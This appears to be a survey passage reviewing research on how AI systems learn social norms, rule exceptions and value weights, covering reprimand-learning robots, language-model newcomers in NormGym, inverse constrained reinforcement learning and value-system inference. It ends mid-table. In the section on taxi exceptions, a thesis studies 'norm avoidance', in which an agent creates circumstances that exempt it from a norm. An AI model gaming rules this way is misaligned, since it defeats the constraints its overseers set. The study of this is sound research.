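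In *Normative Testimony and Belief Functions*, Olson and Forbus (2024) combine statements from several people to infer what a group believes. In their example, a visitor wants to know whether to take off her shoes in someone's house. After hearing various opinions, including one from a person under pressure, she is quite certain that wearing shoes is not required but unsure whether it is forbidden.

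### Learning from disapproval

People's reactions can be evidence of whether an act is allowed when nobody states the norm. Olson and Forbus give the example of a mother who shakes her head after her child yells in a shop, but they leave learning from such scenes to later work.

Tan, Brawer and Scassellati (2019), in *That's Mine! Learning Ownership Relations and Norms for Robots*, built a robot that learns from reprimands. When the robot tries to throw away a red object and a user says "No Baxter, that's mine!", it infers that it must not throw this object away, that the object belongs to the speaker, and that there is a general norm against throwing away the speaker's things.

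In a simulation with 20 blocks, the robot had to throw away everything it was allowed to, and was corrected after each mistake. It made 6.3 mistakes on average, whereas a robot that treated everything as allowed would have made 15. But corrections do not always identify the norm. When the robot had the permissions for only a quarter of the blocks, its rules still predicted about 79 per cent of the permissions, but they often differed considerably from the true rules.

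This robot assumes that whatever nobody has forbidden is allowed, the opposite of the supermarket learner's assumption. It can try new things, but it has to offend people to find out what they object to. Half a dozen mistakes may be acceptable when they involve coloured blocks, but not when they injure people. A designer could forbid dangerous actions from the start and let the robot learn the other prohibitions from complaints.

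A robot could avoid some of these mistakes by learning from the mistakes of other people. Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021), in *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, trained agents that see every sanction in their community, including those aimed at others. Each agent learns to predict which behaviour the group would punish. If an agent could have punished another but did not, this counts as approval. In a supermarket, staff object when someone leaves without paying, but nobody objects when a shopper takes a long route to the baskets, so a robot could learn that paying is a duty and taking the short route is not.

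Silence is weaker evidence than this rule implies, because a witness may be too timid or too busy to object. Disapproval can also be ambiguous, since drivers, as Vinitsky and colleagues point out, honk both to scold one another and to warn of danger.

### Newcomers who copy too much

*A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026) defines norms by conventional patterns of sanctioning and conjectures that newcomers adopt a group's norms through observation. In *NormGym*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models can learn norms this way. Each model controlled a newcomer in a simulated café, shop or similar place with a hidden, arbitrary norm, such as which door to leave by. A red cross marked anyone who broke it.

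After 200 steps of learning, Claude Opus 5, the best of the seven models, completed its task without a violation in 55.3 per cent of test episodes in the same layout. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 44 per cent of episodes, but in 90.7 per cent when the researchers told it the norm, so it mostly had trouble learning the norm rather than following it.

The models learned most from being sanctioned themselves, less from seeing others sanctioned, and hardly anything from watching people comply. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol believed that agents had to keep their distance from members of other groups. It then saw 173 moves that broke this supposed norm without any sanction, which was enough evidence to reject it, but it revised this belief only after it was sanctioned itself.

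Li and colleagues also checked whether GPT-5.6 Sol would mistake a habit for a norm. They chose eight norms that the model had followed perfectly and gave all the other agents an unrelated habit that nobody enforced. The model never identified the habit as the norm, and it still followed six of the eight norms perfectly.

*Reading the Room* (Wynn, Satija and colleagues, 2026) found much more copying. A newcomer joined a group that discussed exam questions, and the others refused to share their reasoning unless its messages followed a hidden norm, such as replacing "because" with the made-up word "brimble". Some members also had quirks that nobody enforced. The newcomers copied these quirks too, and many did so more often than they followed the norm. Systems that paid attention to refusals copied the quirks somewhat less.

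The researchers then limited messages to 200 words and introduced quirks that used up many of them, such as writing a sonnet before answering. The newcomers still copied the quirks, and became worse at both answering the questions and following the norm. Children, by contrast, copy fewer unnecessary actions when copying has a downside. The two experiments may have had different results partly because they used different sanctions. A red cross appears at the moment of the offence, whereas a refusal shows only that something in a message was wrong. Wynn and colleagues note that people often express disapproval in similarly uninformative ways, such as silence or avoidance.

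### Norms that people enforce but should not

Even a learner that interpreted every sanction correctly would learn only what a group enforces. Members of a shoplifting gang, for example, might scold one who stopped to pay. Vinitsky and colleagues acknowledge that real norms can discriminate unfairly, and their agents reinforce patterns that arose by chance. Olson and Forbus concede that their system could learn outdated gender standards or racial stereotypes because it cannot criticise what people teach it.

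*A Formal Theory of Norms* (Olson, 2025) therefore adds a moral reasoner that helps an agent decide which norms to adopt from others. Olson defines morality as a set of objective norms that may not exist in the minds or behaviour of any population. On that definition, no record of behaviour or sanctions could establish what is moral on its own, and the agent would need some moral principles before it started observing others.

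## Traffic rules with exceptions

A driver who goes through a red light because a police officer is waving her on breaks no rule. The rule to stop at red has an exception for officers' signals, so the two do not conflict. But a program that watches her detects only a car crossing on red. It has to infer whether she broke the rule, put another rule first or acted under an exception.

Even a short traffic rule can have exceptions and depend on definitions. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (Neufeld, 2022) gives the example of a law that forbids drivers to proceed at a red light but permits them to turn right if it is safe. To apply this law, a car also needs a rule that turning right counts as proceeding and a definition of what is unsafe, such as moving within a metre of another object. Neufeld expresses such rules in a defeasible logic, but a person has to write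 them and set their order of priority for cases where they conflict.

*Neuro-Symbolic Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Deane and Ray, 2025) presents a method for learning both the rules and their exceptions from recorded driving. The method is a form of inverse constrained reinforcement learning, which *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) defines as inferring from demonstrations the implicit constraints that experts follow.

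### Inferring limits from detours

In this kind of learning, the program is given the reward the demonstrator is seeking and has to infer which actions the demonstrator is not allowed to take. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2020) illustrates this with a bridge where a lion is waiting. An agent given only the reward takes the short route over the bridge, but one that has also seen an expert take a longer route can infer that something is wrong with the bridge, even without information about the lion.

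Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned this idea into a calculation. They apply noisy rationality to whole trajectories, so the probability of a trajectory ξ with total reward R(ξ) is

P(ξ) = exp(R(ξ)) / Z

where Z is the sum of exp(R) over all the trajectories that the constraints allow. Forbidding some trajectories makes Z smaller and all the others more probable. The best constraint is therefore the one that removes the trajectories the demonstrator would most probably have taken without it, but none that the demonstrator did take.

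Suppose drivers lose one point per step and can reach a village in 4 steps across the grass, 6 steps by road or 12 steps through a tunnel. Without constraints, the formula gives the road a probability of 0.12, so the chance that ten drivers in a row take it is less than one in a billion. If the grass is off limits, the probability of the road rises to 0.998, and ten road trips in a row are no longer surprising.

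The program adds constraints one at a time, starting with the most helpful. It stops when the next one would reduce the relative entropy between the recordings and the prediction by less than a threshold, 0.1 in the main tests. In the example, forbidding the grass reduces the relative entropy by 2.1 and forbidding the tunnel reduces it by less than 0.003, so the program forbids only the grass. Scobee and Sastry prove that the constraints chosen this way rule out at least 63 per cent as much probability as the best set of the same size.

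The supermarket learner would also have inferred a ban on using the tunnel, because nobody used it. Scobee and Sastry's program infers a prohibition only if breaking it would have been worthwhile, so it infers fewer false ones. But it also misses real prohibitions that nobody has a reason to break. In a simulated grid of 81 cells, it found several of the real prohibitions from 100 demonstrations but missed a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left. The goal was in the bottom right corner, so there would rarely have been a reason to move that way even without the ban.

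Scobee and Sastry also ran the program on recordings of 16 volunteers walking around an obstacle on the floor. The program correctly inferred an obstacle in the middle, but it also marked three permitted cells as forbidden. The researchers had used recordings of people crossing the empty floor to learn which routes people prefer when nothing is in the way. This step matters because any preference missing from the assumed reward looks like a constraint, as with the carer who walked round a bed to stretch her legs.

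Exceptions are a more serious problem for this method. If one driver in a thousand crosses the grass to let an ambulance pass, the program has to reject a ban on crossing the grass, because that driver's recording would be impossible under the ban. Scobee and Sastry acknowledge that the program can learn a constraint only if every demonstration respects it.

### One rule and one exception

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning Through Logic Constraint Inference* (2023) combined IRL with inductive logic programming, which searches for general if-then rules that cover a set of examples. Such a rule can apply on any map, unlike a list of forbidden squares, which applies only to the map it came from. But Deane and Ray (2025) say in *Symplex* that existing methods of this kind learn only hard constraints and cannot adjust those constraints when new recordings contradict them.

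Deane and Ray's program, also called Symplex, starts with recordings of experts and a model of the world that contains a goal but no constraints. It learns the rule "stay on the road" as follows:

1. A neural network learns by trial and error how to reach the goal. Nothing discourages it from leaving the road, so the car cuts across the grass.
2. The program looks for a move that the network considers best but that no expert made, such as driving east onto the grass from a certain square.
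3. A logic learner called ACUITY generalises from this move to a rule.
4. The program subtracts a penalty from the reward for every move the rule forbids, and the network trains again.

The rule from step 3 is a line of logic that people can read:

invalid(A) :- at(A, B, C), go(A, D), move(B, C, D, E, F), ¬onRoad(E, F)

In words, a move A is invalid if it would take the car from position (B, C) in direction D to a position (E, F) that is not on the road. In the same way, the program learns a rule against entering a junction when the light is red.

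The exception comes from new recordings on a larger map, where a pothole blocks the road. To get past it, a car has to leave the road, drive around the pothole and return. A hard ban on leaving the road would leave the car stuck. Symplex repeats its cycle and learns another rule:

invalid(A) :- at(A, B, C), beforePothole(B, C, D), not(go(A, D))

This rule forbids every move in front of the pothole except direction D, so D must lead around it. Symplex gives newer rules larger penalties, so the car accepts the smaller penalty for leaving the road and continues to its goal.

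Deane and Ray report that in simulated traffic their method learned hard constraints more accurately and efficiently than existing methods. In the pothole test, the program could add the new rule without restarting its training. The test is a demonstration with one obstacle. The program needed a term for potholes to express this exception, and the designers had already given it "beforePothole", so it only had to learn what to do there.

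A person can also help the program find exceptions earlier. When the program first proposes "stay on the road", a user can reject the rule or show it an example with a pothole. In the 2025 doctoral thesis *Neurosymbolic learning of constrained behavioural policies through environmental exploration and expert interaction*, Deane reports that such help led to more accurate rules sooner in the game Pac-Man, and that a user study confirmed the benefit.

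### Outweighing a rule or suspending it

Deane and Ray call their constraints defeasible, but the rule about staying on the road still applies when there is a pothole. The car incurs a penalty for every move off the road, as the vacuum cleaner did for every step of dirt. Giving the newer rule a larger penalty is therefore not always enough to make the car avoid the pothole. Suppose the penalty is 10 points for each move off the road and 20 for hitting the pothole. If going around takes three moves off the road, the penalty is 30 points, so the car drives into the pothole. Here the pothole penalty has to be more than three times the penalty for each move off the road, and larger still for a longer obstacle.

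The remaining penalty is useful at the pothole because it encourages the car to return to the road quickly. It makes less sense when a police officer waves the car through a red light, since a penalty for crossing would give the car a reason to avoid junctions with officers. In Neufeld's logic, by contrast, a permission can block a prohibition, so a car that uses the permission receives no penalty.

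The learned rules are also less readable than they seem. "Stay on the road" includes no exception for potholes, and the two rules contradict each other when there is one ahead. Readers need to know the penalties to predict what the car will do. A single rule with the exception written into it would be clearer. *FLoRA* (2025), a system that learns rules for scoring a car's planned path, is designed to capture such dependencies between rules, for example that a car may sometimes exceed the speed limit while overtaking.

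### Should the newest rule win?

Letting later rules override earlier ones makes some sense. A learner usually meets common situations before rare ones, so it tends to learn a general rule before its exceptions. A new recording that contradicts an old rule is also evidence that the rule was too broad.

However, the order in which a program learns rules need not reflect the drivers' priorities. Suppose a car first learns in a town centre where an officer directs the traffic, and infers that it must not stand still when an officer waves it on. It then learns in a suburb without officers that it must not enter a junction on red. The rule it learned second has the larger penalty, so the next time an officer waves it through a red light, the car does not move. If it had learned in the suburb first, it would have learned from the same recordings to go.

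Favouring the most recent evidence was better justified in the calculus of Olson and colleagues, where a sister first refuses help with cooking and later asks for it. Her later statement overrides her earlier one because she may have changed her mind. In the traffic example, the drivers in the town centre and the suburb follow the same rules throughout, and only the learner's experience changes.

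Preferring the more specific rule would not solve the officer case either. Officers also wave drivers through green lights, and most red lights have no officer, so neither rule is a special case of the other.

Ranking by age also creates priorities between rules that never conflicted in the recordings. The pothole rule came after the red-light rule, so its penalty is larger. The penalties would therefore favour entering a junction on red if that were the only way to avoid a pothole, even if no expert had ever done this. The recordings do support ranking the pothole rule above the road rule, because an expert who drives around the pothole breaks the road rule to keep the pothole rule. A safer learner would rank two rules only on evidence of this kind, as Kasenberg and Scheutz's grid-world learner does, and ask a person about other pairs.

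### Norms that depend on context

Guo and colleagues' context-sensitive norm IRL makes the strength of a norm depend on the circumstances, so the order of the recordings matters less. It learns one reward function for each norm and another for the task. A neural network takes the current state and context as input and gives each reward function a score, and the scores add up to one. The agent then maximises either the sum of the reward functions weighted by their scores or only the reward function with the highest score. At a junction, an officer waving could directly lower the score of "stop at red".

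Guo and colleagues tested this on a simulated waiter at a cocktail party. The waiter has to cross a room to the kitchen, approaching guests who want something and avoiding those who don't. The context is which guests currently want something. If this were part of the state, five guests would give 32 combinations, and each round of the calculation would take 32² = 1,024 times as long. With separate reward functions for the five guests and the kitchen, each round takes only six times as long.

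In a second test, a supply car follows a marathon runner and should drive to a supply point only if the runner stops there for a break. With one supply point, the new method learned when to stay away, but two of three standard IRL methods did not. With five supply points, Guo and colleagues compared their method only with the fastest standard one, because the other two took too long. Their method learned to help the runner while seldom interrupting, and the standard method did worse at helping.

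The demonstrators in both tests were programs, and the researchers chose in advance what the agent could notice, such as whether it was next to a guest. The method also assumes that the agent's actions do not change the context, which is true of the weather but not of an officer who waves a car on because it is blocking the junction. Nobody can read the exceptions from the network's scores, so the car could not explain that it crossed on red because of the officer.

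### Exceptions for a taxi

*What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* represents exceptions as arguments that people can read. In its main example, the norm "do not stop on the road" has an exception for taxis, because they have to let passengers in and out. The taxi company accepts that this exception does not apply to a taxi that is out of service, and the police add that it does not apply on a high-speed road or when a parking space is nearby.

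The program treats each of these points as an argument that attacks another. "This is a taxi" attacks the norm, and "there is a parking space nearby" attacks "this is a taxi". An argument stands if nothing attacks it or if other arguments defeat all its attackers. If a taxi in service stops on an ordinary road with no parking space nearby, the exception stands and the taxi does not violate the norm. If there is a parking space nearby, the exception fails and the norm applies. When two arguments attack each other, the program can use a ranking of the people or organisations behind them, such as the police above the taxi company. This ranking then matters more than the order in which the program learned the exceptions.

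The system as a whole combines learned and supplied parts:

| Part | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| The norms, such as "do not stop on the road" | Supplied |
| The facts the program can recognise, such as "high-speed road" | Supplied |
| The ranking of the police, the taxi company and others | Supplied |
| The exceptions and their own exceptions | Written by hand, or learned from data on behaviour by an algorithm called ARIA |
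| How to drive while keeping the norms | Learned by reinforcement learning |

Somebody must therefore give ARIA the norm before it can learn when the norm does not apply. Learning only the exceptions is easier than learning both, and traffic law already states most of the norms. But frequent violations can look like exceptions. If many drivers stop on the road outside a popular bakery, ARIA could learn that the norm does not apply there. The thesis tests ARIA on standard classification datasets and the taxi in a separate simulation, so the results do not show how well a taxi would drive with exceptions learned from recordings.

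The taxi prioritizes limiting violations over earning reward, which it can do because it estimates violations and reward separately. Symplex instead subtracts penalties from the reward. According to the thesis, such penalties are flawed because a large enough reward can make any violation worthwhile.

Another risk of exceptions without a penalty is that an agent may deliberately create the circumstances in which a norm no longer applies. The thesis calls this norm avoidance. For example, a taxi that is out of service could switch itself into service for a minute so that it may stop on the road. The thesis proposes ways to discourage this and tests them in small simulated worlds, including some where the agent could reach its goal without avoiding the norm. Under Symplex, a car would have less reason to seek out exceptions, because it would still be penalized for breaking the older rule.

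## Firefighters and drivers: how much each value counts, and for whom

Values such as comfort or professionalism are vaguer than a rule like "stop at red", so a learner has to find out what they mean in a particular setting before it can tell how much they matter to someone. *Learning the value systems of agents with preference-based and inverse reinforcement learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2026) divides this problem into two stages. The program first learns the value grounding, which is how well any trajectory serves each value. It then observes one agent's behaviour and infers the agent's value system, which is the relative importance the agent gives to those values.

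### Scores and weights

Each trajectory τ has a score Aᵢ(τ) for each value i, which is the sum of the rewards for its individual steps. An agent's overall score for the trajectory is a weighted sum:

A(τ) = w₁A₁(τ) + w₂A₂(τ) + … + wₘAₘ(τ)

No weight is negative, and the agent tries to get the highest overall score. In the paper's example, a driver can take a short route through a congested city centre or a slightly slower motorway route that uses much less fuel. Efficiency has twice the weight of sustainability.

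| Route | Efficiency | Sustainability | Overall score (weights 2 and 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| City centre | −1.8 | −2.0 | −5.6 |
| Motorway | −2.1 | −1.2 | −5.4 |

The driver cares more about time than fuel but takes the motorway because it saves enough fuel to make up for the delay. This result depends on the units. If the unit of fuel were ten times as large, the sustainability scores would be −0.20 and −0.12, and the same weights would favour the city centre, which would score −3.80 against the motorway's −4.32. So the claim that efficiency counts twice as much as sustainability has no definite meaning without the grounding.

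A program could try to learn the grounding by watching someone who cares about only one value, but this would reveal only that person's favourite options. If they always choose a over b and c, an observer learns nothing about how b compares with c. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues instead give the program pairs of trajectories, with a number for each pair and each value:

y = exp(A(τ)) / (exp(A(τ)) + exp(A(τ′)))

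The number y is 0.5 if both trajectories serve the value equally well, and it approaches 1 as τ's advantage over τ′ grows. When the city centre is compared with the motorway, y is 0.57 for efficiency and 0.31 for sustainability. The logarithm of y/(1 − y) recovers the difference between the scores, which is 0.3 for efficiency and −0.8 for sustainability. A neural network then learns rewards that reproduce these numbers.

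A plain ranking would show that the city centre is faster and the motorway greener, but not whether the fuel saved makes up for the time lost. The paper proves that, with exact numbers, the learned scores differ from the true ones only by a constant if the network fits the numbers perfectly and a chain of comparisons links all the trajectories. The constant is the same for every trajectory, so it doesn't change which one is better.

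People cannot report that one trajectory is better than another to a degree of 0.57. The paper suggests having them rate trajectories on a scale and calculating that degree, y, from the ratings, but its experiments took exact numbers from the simulations. They also used 10,000 comparisons for each value in one simulation and 7,000 in the other.

### Going in or finding out more

In one simulation, a firefighter at a high-rise fire can evacuate occupants, contain the fire, attack it aggressively, prepare equipment or gather information. Each of the 400 states specifies how intense the fire is, how many people are inside, whether the equipment is ready, how well the firefighter knows the building and whether the firefighter is hurt. The two values are professionalism, which means good firefighting practice, and "proximity", which means saving as many lives as possible whatever the risk.

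The researchers wrote rules that score every action on both values. For a fire at level 4 in a building the firefighter does not know, two of the scores are:

| Action | Professionalism | Proximity |
|---|---|---|
| Evacuate occupants | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| Gather information | 1.0 | −0.5 |

If we consider only this step, a firefighter whose weight for professionalism is above 0.65 should gather information, and one with a lower weight should go in.

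Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues simulated six firefighters, whose weights for professionalism ranged from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.2. The program recovered every weight to within 0.002. It also predicted, with more than 99 per cent accuracy, which of two random trajectories each firefighter would prefer.

Two features of the test made this easier. The firefighters were noisily rational, so even a small change in their weights changed how often they took each action. If the two actions above were the only ones and β were 1, a firefighter with a weight of 0.6 for professionalism would go in 53 per cent of the time, and one with a weight of 0.8 would do so 42 per cent of the time. The researchers also gave the program each firefighter's exact policy, so it did not have to estimate such percentages from recordings. Real firefighters would be harder to tell apart. The simulated firefighter who cared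 only about professionalism scored 4.9 on it per episode, and the one who gave it no weight still scored 4.3.

The accuracy figures also don't show whether the rules describe professionalism well. According to the paper's text, evacuating people is less professional when the firefighter knows little about the building. But the printed rule lowers the score for evacuating by 0.1 when the firefighter knows the building well. This may be a slip, but the researchers measured accuracy against their own rules, so a program that learned a wrong rule perfectly would get the same accuracy as one that learned the right rule perfectly.

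### Different drivers on the same routes

The other simulation uses part of the Shanghai road network, with 714 road segments. A driver chooses one segment after another until it reaches its destination. The values are sustainability, comfort and efficiency, and the driver loses points for fuel, discomfort and time. The researchers simulated ten drivers with different weights, each of which always took its best route. The program matched all their routes exactly, except where two routes were equally good, but it did not always recover their weights. Four of the ten results were:

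| True weights (sustainability, comfort, efficiency) | Recovered weights | Preferences predicted |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 1 | 0.012, 0.011, 0.977 | 99.2% |
| 0, 0.33, 0.67 | 0.148, 0.405, 0.447 | 95.0% |
| 0.67, 0.33, 0 | 0.541, 0.318, 0.141 | 97.8% |
| 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.335, 0.351, 0.314 | 98.3% |

The driver in the second row does not care about fuel, but the program inferred that it did. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues attribute this to the correlation between fuel and time. For the same distance, driving on a residential street in the simulation uses 20 units of fuel and takes 67 units of time, while driving on a primary road uses 12 and takes 14. A driver who avoids residential streets to save time therefore also saves fuel, and an observer cannot tell which saving the driver wanted. Since the two values seldom conflict, the driver's choices are consistent with a wide range of relative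 weights.

The driver that ignored fuel and the driver that weighed all three values equally took almost the same routes. Their average scores per trip differed by no more than 0.002 on any value, out of totals between 4.8 and 9.0. Unlike the firefighters, the drivers never chose a slightly worse option, so changing their weights affected their behavior only when it changed which route was best.

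### A new road

The wrong weights do no harm as long as fuel and time rise and fall together. If a road saves the driver in the second row one unit of time but is less comfortable, the driver gains 0.67 from the time saved and loses 0.33 for each unit of discomfort, so it accepts up to 0.67/0.33 = 2.03 units of discomfort. If the road also saves a unit of fuel, an agent with the recovered weights accepts up to (0.447 + 0.148)/0.405 = 1.47 units. The driver and the agent disagree only about roads with between 1.47 and 2.03 units of discomfort, and a city may have none.

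If the road instead uses one more unit of fuel, the driver's limit is still 2.03, but the limit with the recovered weights falls to (0.447 − 0.148)/0.405 = 0.74. A new expressway that is fast, uncomfortable and heavy on fuel could easily fall between these limits:

| Road | Fuel | Discomfort | Time | Total cost, true weights | Total cost, recovered weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old road | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3.67 | 3.45 |
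| Expressway | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3.33 | 3.55 |

The driver would take the expressway, but a car with the recovered weights would stay on the old road, even though it had matched every route the driver took before the expressway opened.

The test results already showed a sign of this problem. For this driver, the program misjudged one in twenty comparisons between random trips, which include trade-offs that do not arise between the best routes. The researchers could detect these errors because they knew the true weights. To find such errors with a human driver, a designer would need to observe choices on roads where fuel and time conflict.

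### What the simulations assumed

The simulated drivers and firefighters acted only on the listed values. Any other motive would distort the inferred weights, just as a missing norm would in the grid world. The program can in principle infer weights from recorded trajectories, but in both simulations it received exact policies, so the results don't show how many trajectories it would need.

The method also assumes that everyone means roughly the same thing by each value. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption can fail, for example in a multicultural society. Fairness can mean a balance of give and take or an equal division of work. Two coworkers who both care greatly about fairness could make opposite choices, and a program with a single definition would infer that one of them did not care about it.

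Weighted sums generally cannot express a strict order of priority between values. A single set of weights also cannot describe a driver who usually puts efficiency first but puts sustainability first in densely populated areas. *An Architecture for Learning Context-based Value Systems* (Holgado-Sánchez, Ossowski and Billhardt, 2025), which gives the driver example, therefore proposes a model for learning value systems that depend on context.

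The method accounts for norms only through the consequences of breaking them, such as the chance of a fine. If a driver stops at a red light on an empty street at night, where nobody could catch them, the program can attribute the stop only to fuel, comfort or time. It cannot infer that the driver stopped because the law requires it.

### Train travellers with different priorities

In an earlier study, *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences*, Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2025) analysed a survey in which 388 train travellers in Switzerland each chose between two routes nine times. The researchers assumed that the travellers cared about time, cost and comfort. A single set of weights for all the travellers accounted for 80.7 per cent of the choices and gave comfort a weight of 0.99.

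The travellers probably did care about time and money. The researchers had defined one route as more comfortable than another if it had fewer changes and more frequent trains. In 28 per cent of the choices, one route had fewer changes and the other had more frequent trains, so the definition didn't settle which was more comfortable, and the program could rank them either way. The researchers suspect that this affected the results. The program's inputs also included journey times and prices, so it may have ranked a cheap or fast route as more comfortable when that better explained the choices.

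Dividing the travellers into three groups, each with its own weights, raised the figure to 84.5 per cent. About 262 travellers mainly wanted comfort, 88 mainly wanted to save time and 38 mainly wanted to save money. Business travellers made up 23 per cent of the time-saving group, compared with 9 per cent of all travellers. Shoppers made up 16 per cent of the money-saving group and 8 per cent overall. The program had no information about why people were travelling, so the groups reflect a real difference.

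That difference may come from the trips rather than the people. Someone who pays extra for a fast train to a meeting may look for a cheap ticket when going shopping on Saturday. The survey recorded only one purpose per traveller, so it cannot show whether people keep the same priorities from one trip to the next.

The researchers also trained a network with no named values on everyone's choices together, and it reproduced about 96 per cent of them. They conclude that people's preferences are more complex than a weighted sum of simple values. The result weakens the case for sorting travellers into groups, because one reward function for all 388 fitted the choices better than three value systems did. But each traveller judged different pairs of trips, so a flexible network could have fitted individual quirks as if they were shared preferences.

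### A policy for each group

Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, extend the grouping method to step-by-step decisions and learn a policy for each group. The method relies on members' answers to questions and does not learn only by watching them:

1. Members of a society compare pairs of trajectories. For each pair, they judge which trajectory serves each value better and which they prefer overall. The program uses their answers to learn a shared grounding and provisional groups, each with its own weights.
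2. A simulated agent tries out the policies learned so far, and a random selection of members compare the trajectories it produces.
3. The program moves each member to the group whose weights best predict that member's preferences, and then adjusts the weights and the grounding.
4. Reinforcement learning improves the policy for each group, and the program returns to step 2.

The researchers tested this on a version of the firefighter simulation with 15 members, who had five value systems between them, and on a simulated car that has to reach its destination (achievement), respect pedestrians (safety) and avoid bumpy roads (comfort). The car's society had 28 members with 14 value systems. The table shows the share of members' overall preferences that each method predicted in new comparisons.

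| Method | Firefighters | Car |
|---|---|---|
| Grouping from a fixed set of comparisons | 91.5% | 77.1% |
| Existing method that does not learn groups | 92.2% | 89.0% |
| New method | 96.8% | 90.8% |

The new method found four groups of firefighters in eight of ten runs and five in the other two. For the car, it found between four and six groups.

Predicting people's preferences well is not enough to show that an agent will act well on them. The grouping from a fixed set of comparisons predicted 91.5 per cent of the firefighters' preferences, but its policies were incompetent. Reinforcement learning searches for behaviour with a high reward, so it can find trajectories unlike any that the members have judged, for which the learned reward is wrong. Step 2 reduces this problem because members judge what the agent does.

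Step 2 also needs far more answers than people could give. In the firefighter test, each of the 11 members compared 300 pairs of trajectories after every 500 of the program's 200,000 steps. That makes 1.32 million comparisons, or 120,000 per member, and each required a judgement on both values as well as an overall preference. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues accept that real applications would have to use fewer questions. They also found that groups with different weights sometimes ended up with the same policy, so even a correct division into groups may not lead to differences in behaviour.

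### When the groups disagree

Separate policies work well when each person can have their own. A travel app can suggest the fast train to one customer and the cheap one to another. But a fire crew either enters a building or waits, and a car's behaviour affects pedestrians as well as its passengers. In such cases, sorting people into groups shows how they disagree, but somebody still has to decide which policy to use.

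When the fire is at level 4, the firefighter's action can depend on how a society combines its members' weights. Suppose three members have weights of 0.6, 0.6 and 1 for professionalism. By the scores for that step, the first two prefer going in by 0.12 each, and the third prefers gathering information by 0.8. Under a majority vote, the firefighter goes in. Averaging the three weights gives 0.73, which is above the threshold of 0.65, so the firefighter gathers information first. A rule that minimizes the largest loss to any one member gives the same result.

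The members' choices do not show which of these methods is right. Lera-Leri and colleagues count an agent as aligned if it acts as morality requires, but they let either one person or a whole society define morality, which leaves open whose view should prevail when people disagree. They have also developed a way to merge value systems, but someone must make a moral decision about its aim, which can be anything from maximum utility to maximum fairness, according to Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues.

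Adding up or averaging people's scores also requires a common scale. If one person's score for an option is twice another's, the first person may prefer it more strongly, or the two scores may just be on different scales. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues note that a merged value system would need numerical scores for each agent, whereas their method aims only to recover each agent's ranking of the options.

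Errors in the weights can matter here even if they didn't affect the predicted routes. The program matched every route taken by the driver who ignores fuel, but its recovered weights put the old road ahead by 0.11, when the driver actually prefers the expressway by 0.34. If another resident preferred the old road by 0.20, the true scores would add up to a lead of 0.14 for the expressway, while the recovered ones would put the old road ahead by 0.31. A city that relied on the recovered weights would then make the wrong decision by its own standard.

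The result also depends on who belongs to the society. All 15 members in the firefighter test were firefighters. The people waiting on the upper floors have at least as much at stake, but the result would leave out their priorities even if the program learned the firefighters' weights perfectly.

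## The same choice for different reasons: the ultimatum game and asking people

The simulated driver that avoided residential streets saved both fuel and time, so an observer could not tell which it was trying to save. Decisions about sharing money raise the same problem in a simpler form. Economists study them with the ultimatum game, in which two players have a sum of money to split. The proposer demands part of it and offers the rest to the responder. If the responder accepts, each gets their share. Otherwise, neither gets anything.

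Cavalcante Siebert, Mercuur and colleagues note in *Improving Confidence in the Estimation of Values and Norms* (2020) that responders reject offers as high as 40 per cent of the money. A responder who cared only about money would accept any offer above zero, and a proposer who knew this would offer almost nothing. But in the data they use, which cover 5,950 demands and replies, proposers demanded 56 per cent on average in the first round. A proposer who offers half may want a fair split, fear a rejection or follow a custom. The reason matters when the situation changes. If the responder could not reject the offer, a proposer who had only feared rejection would keep everything, while one who wanted a fair split would still offer half.

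### Two proposers with the same demand

Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues built simulated proposers that act on both values and a norm, and tested whether a program could recover their priorities from their demands. The sum to split is 1,000. Two numbers describe each proposer. The first is how much more it values wealth than fairness, which determines what it would demand by its values alone, from 500 (an equal split) upwards. The second is the weight w, between 0 and 1, that it gives to its own values as opposed to the norm:

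demand = w × (demand by its values) + (1 − w) × (demand by the norm)

The proposer estimates the norm as the midpoint between the highest demand that a responder has accepted and the lowest that a responder has rejected. The model does not represent fear of rejection separately. A rejection lowers the proposer's estimate of the norm, so the model cannot distinguish caution from respect for custom.

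Suppose two proposers, Mia and Tom, have each seen a demand of 500 accepted and a demand of 700 rejected, so that the norm is 600. Mia's values alone would have her demand 800, but she gives them a weight of only 0.25. Tom's would have him demand 700, and he gives them a weight of 0.5. Both demand 650:

Mia: 0.25 × 800 + 0.75 × 600 = 650

Tom: 0.5 × 700 + 0.5 × 600 = 650

What they demand next depends on the responder:

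| Reply to the demand of 650 | New norm | Mia's next demand | Tom's next demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept | 675 | 706 | 688 |
| Reject | 575 | 631 | 638 |

Mia follows the norm more closely, so her demands change more when it moves. Accepting an offer moves the norm by 75 and separates the two proposers' demands by about 19, while rejecting it moves the norm by 25 and separates them by about 6. An observer who could choose the reply would therefore accept, to tell the two apart more easily. But no reply can reveal the values of a proposer whose w is zero, because its demands are the same however much it cares about fairness.

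The learning program compared each proposer's demands with the predictions of 19,392 combinations of the two numbers. With one to four rounds of evidence, an average of 69.2 combinations fitted equally well. More rounds helped, but the share of cases with a single best answer levelled off at around 60 per cent, even though the researchers had given the program the exact formula that the proposers used. Nobody has such a formula for people.

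They then let the program intervene in one of two ways. It could play the responder itself, accepting demands higher than any accepted before and rejecting demands lower than any rejected before, which pushes the norm into new territory. Or it could pick an earlier round and ask what the proposer would demand next if the reply had been the opposite. After ten observed rounds, the results were:

| Method | Cases with a single best answer | Average number of extra rounds or questions |
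|---|---|---|
| Observation only | 57.4% | none |
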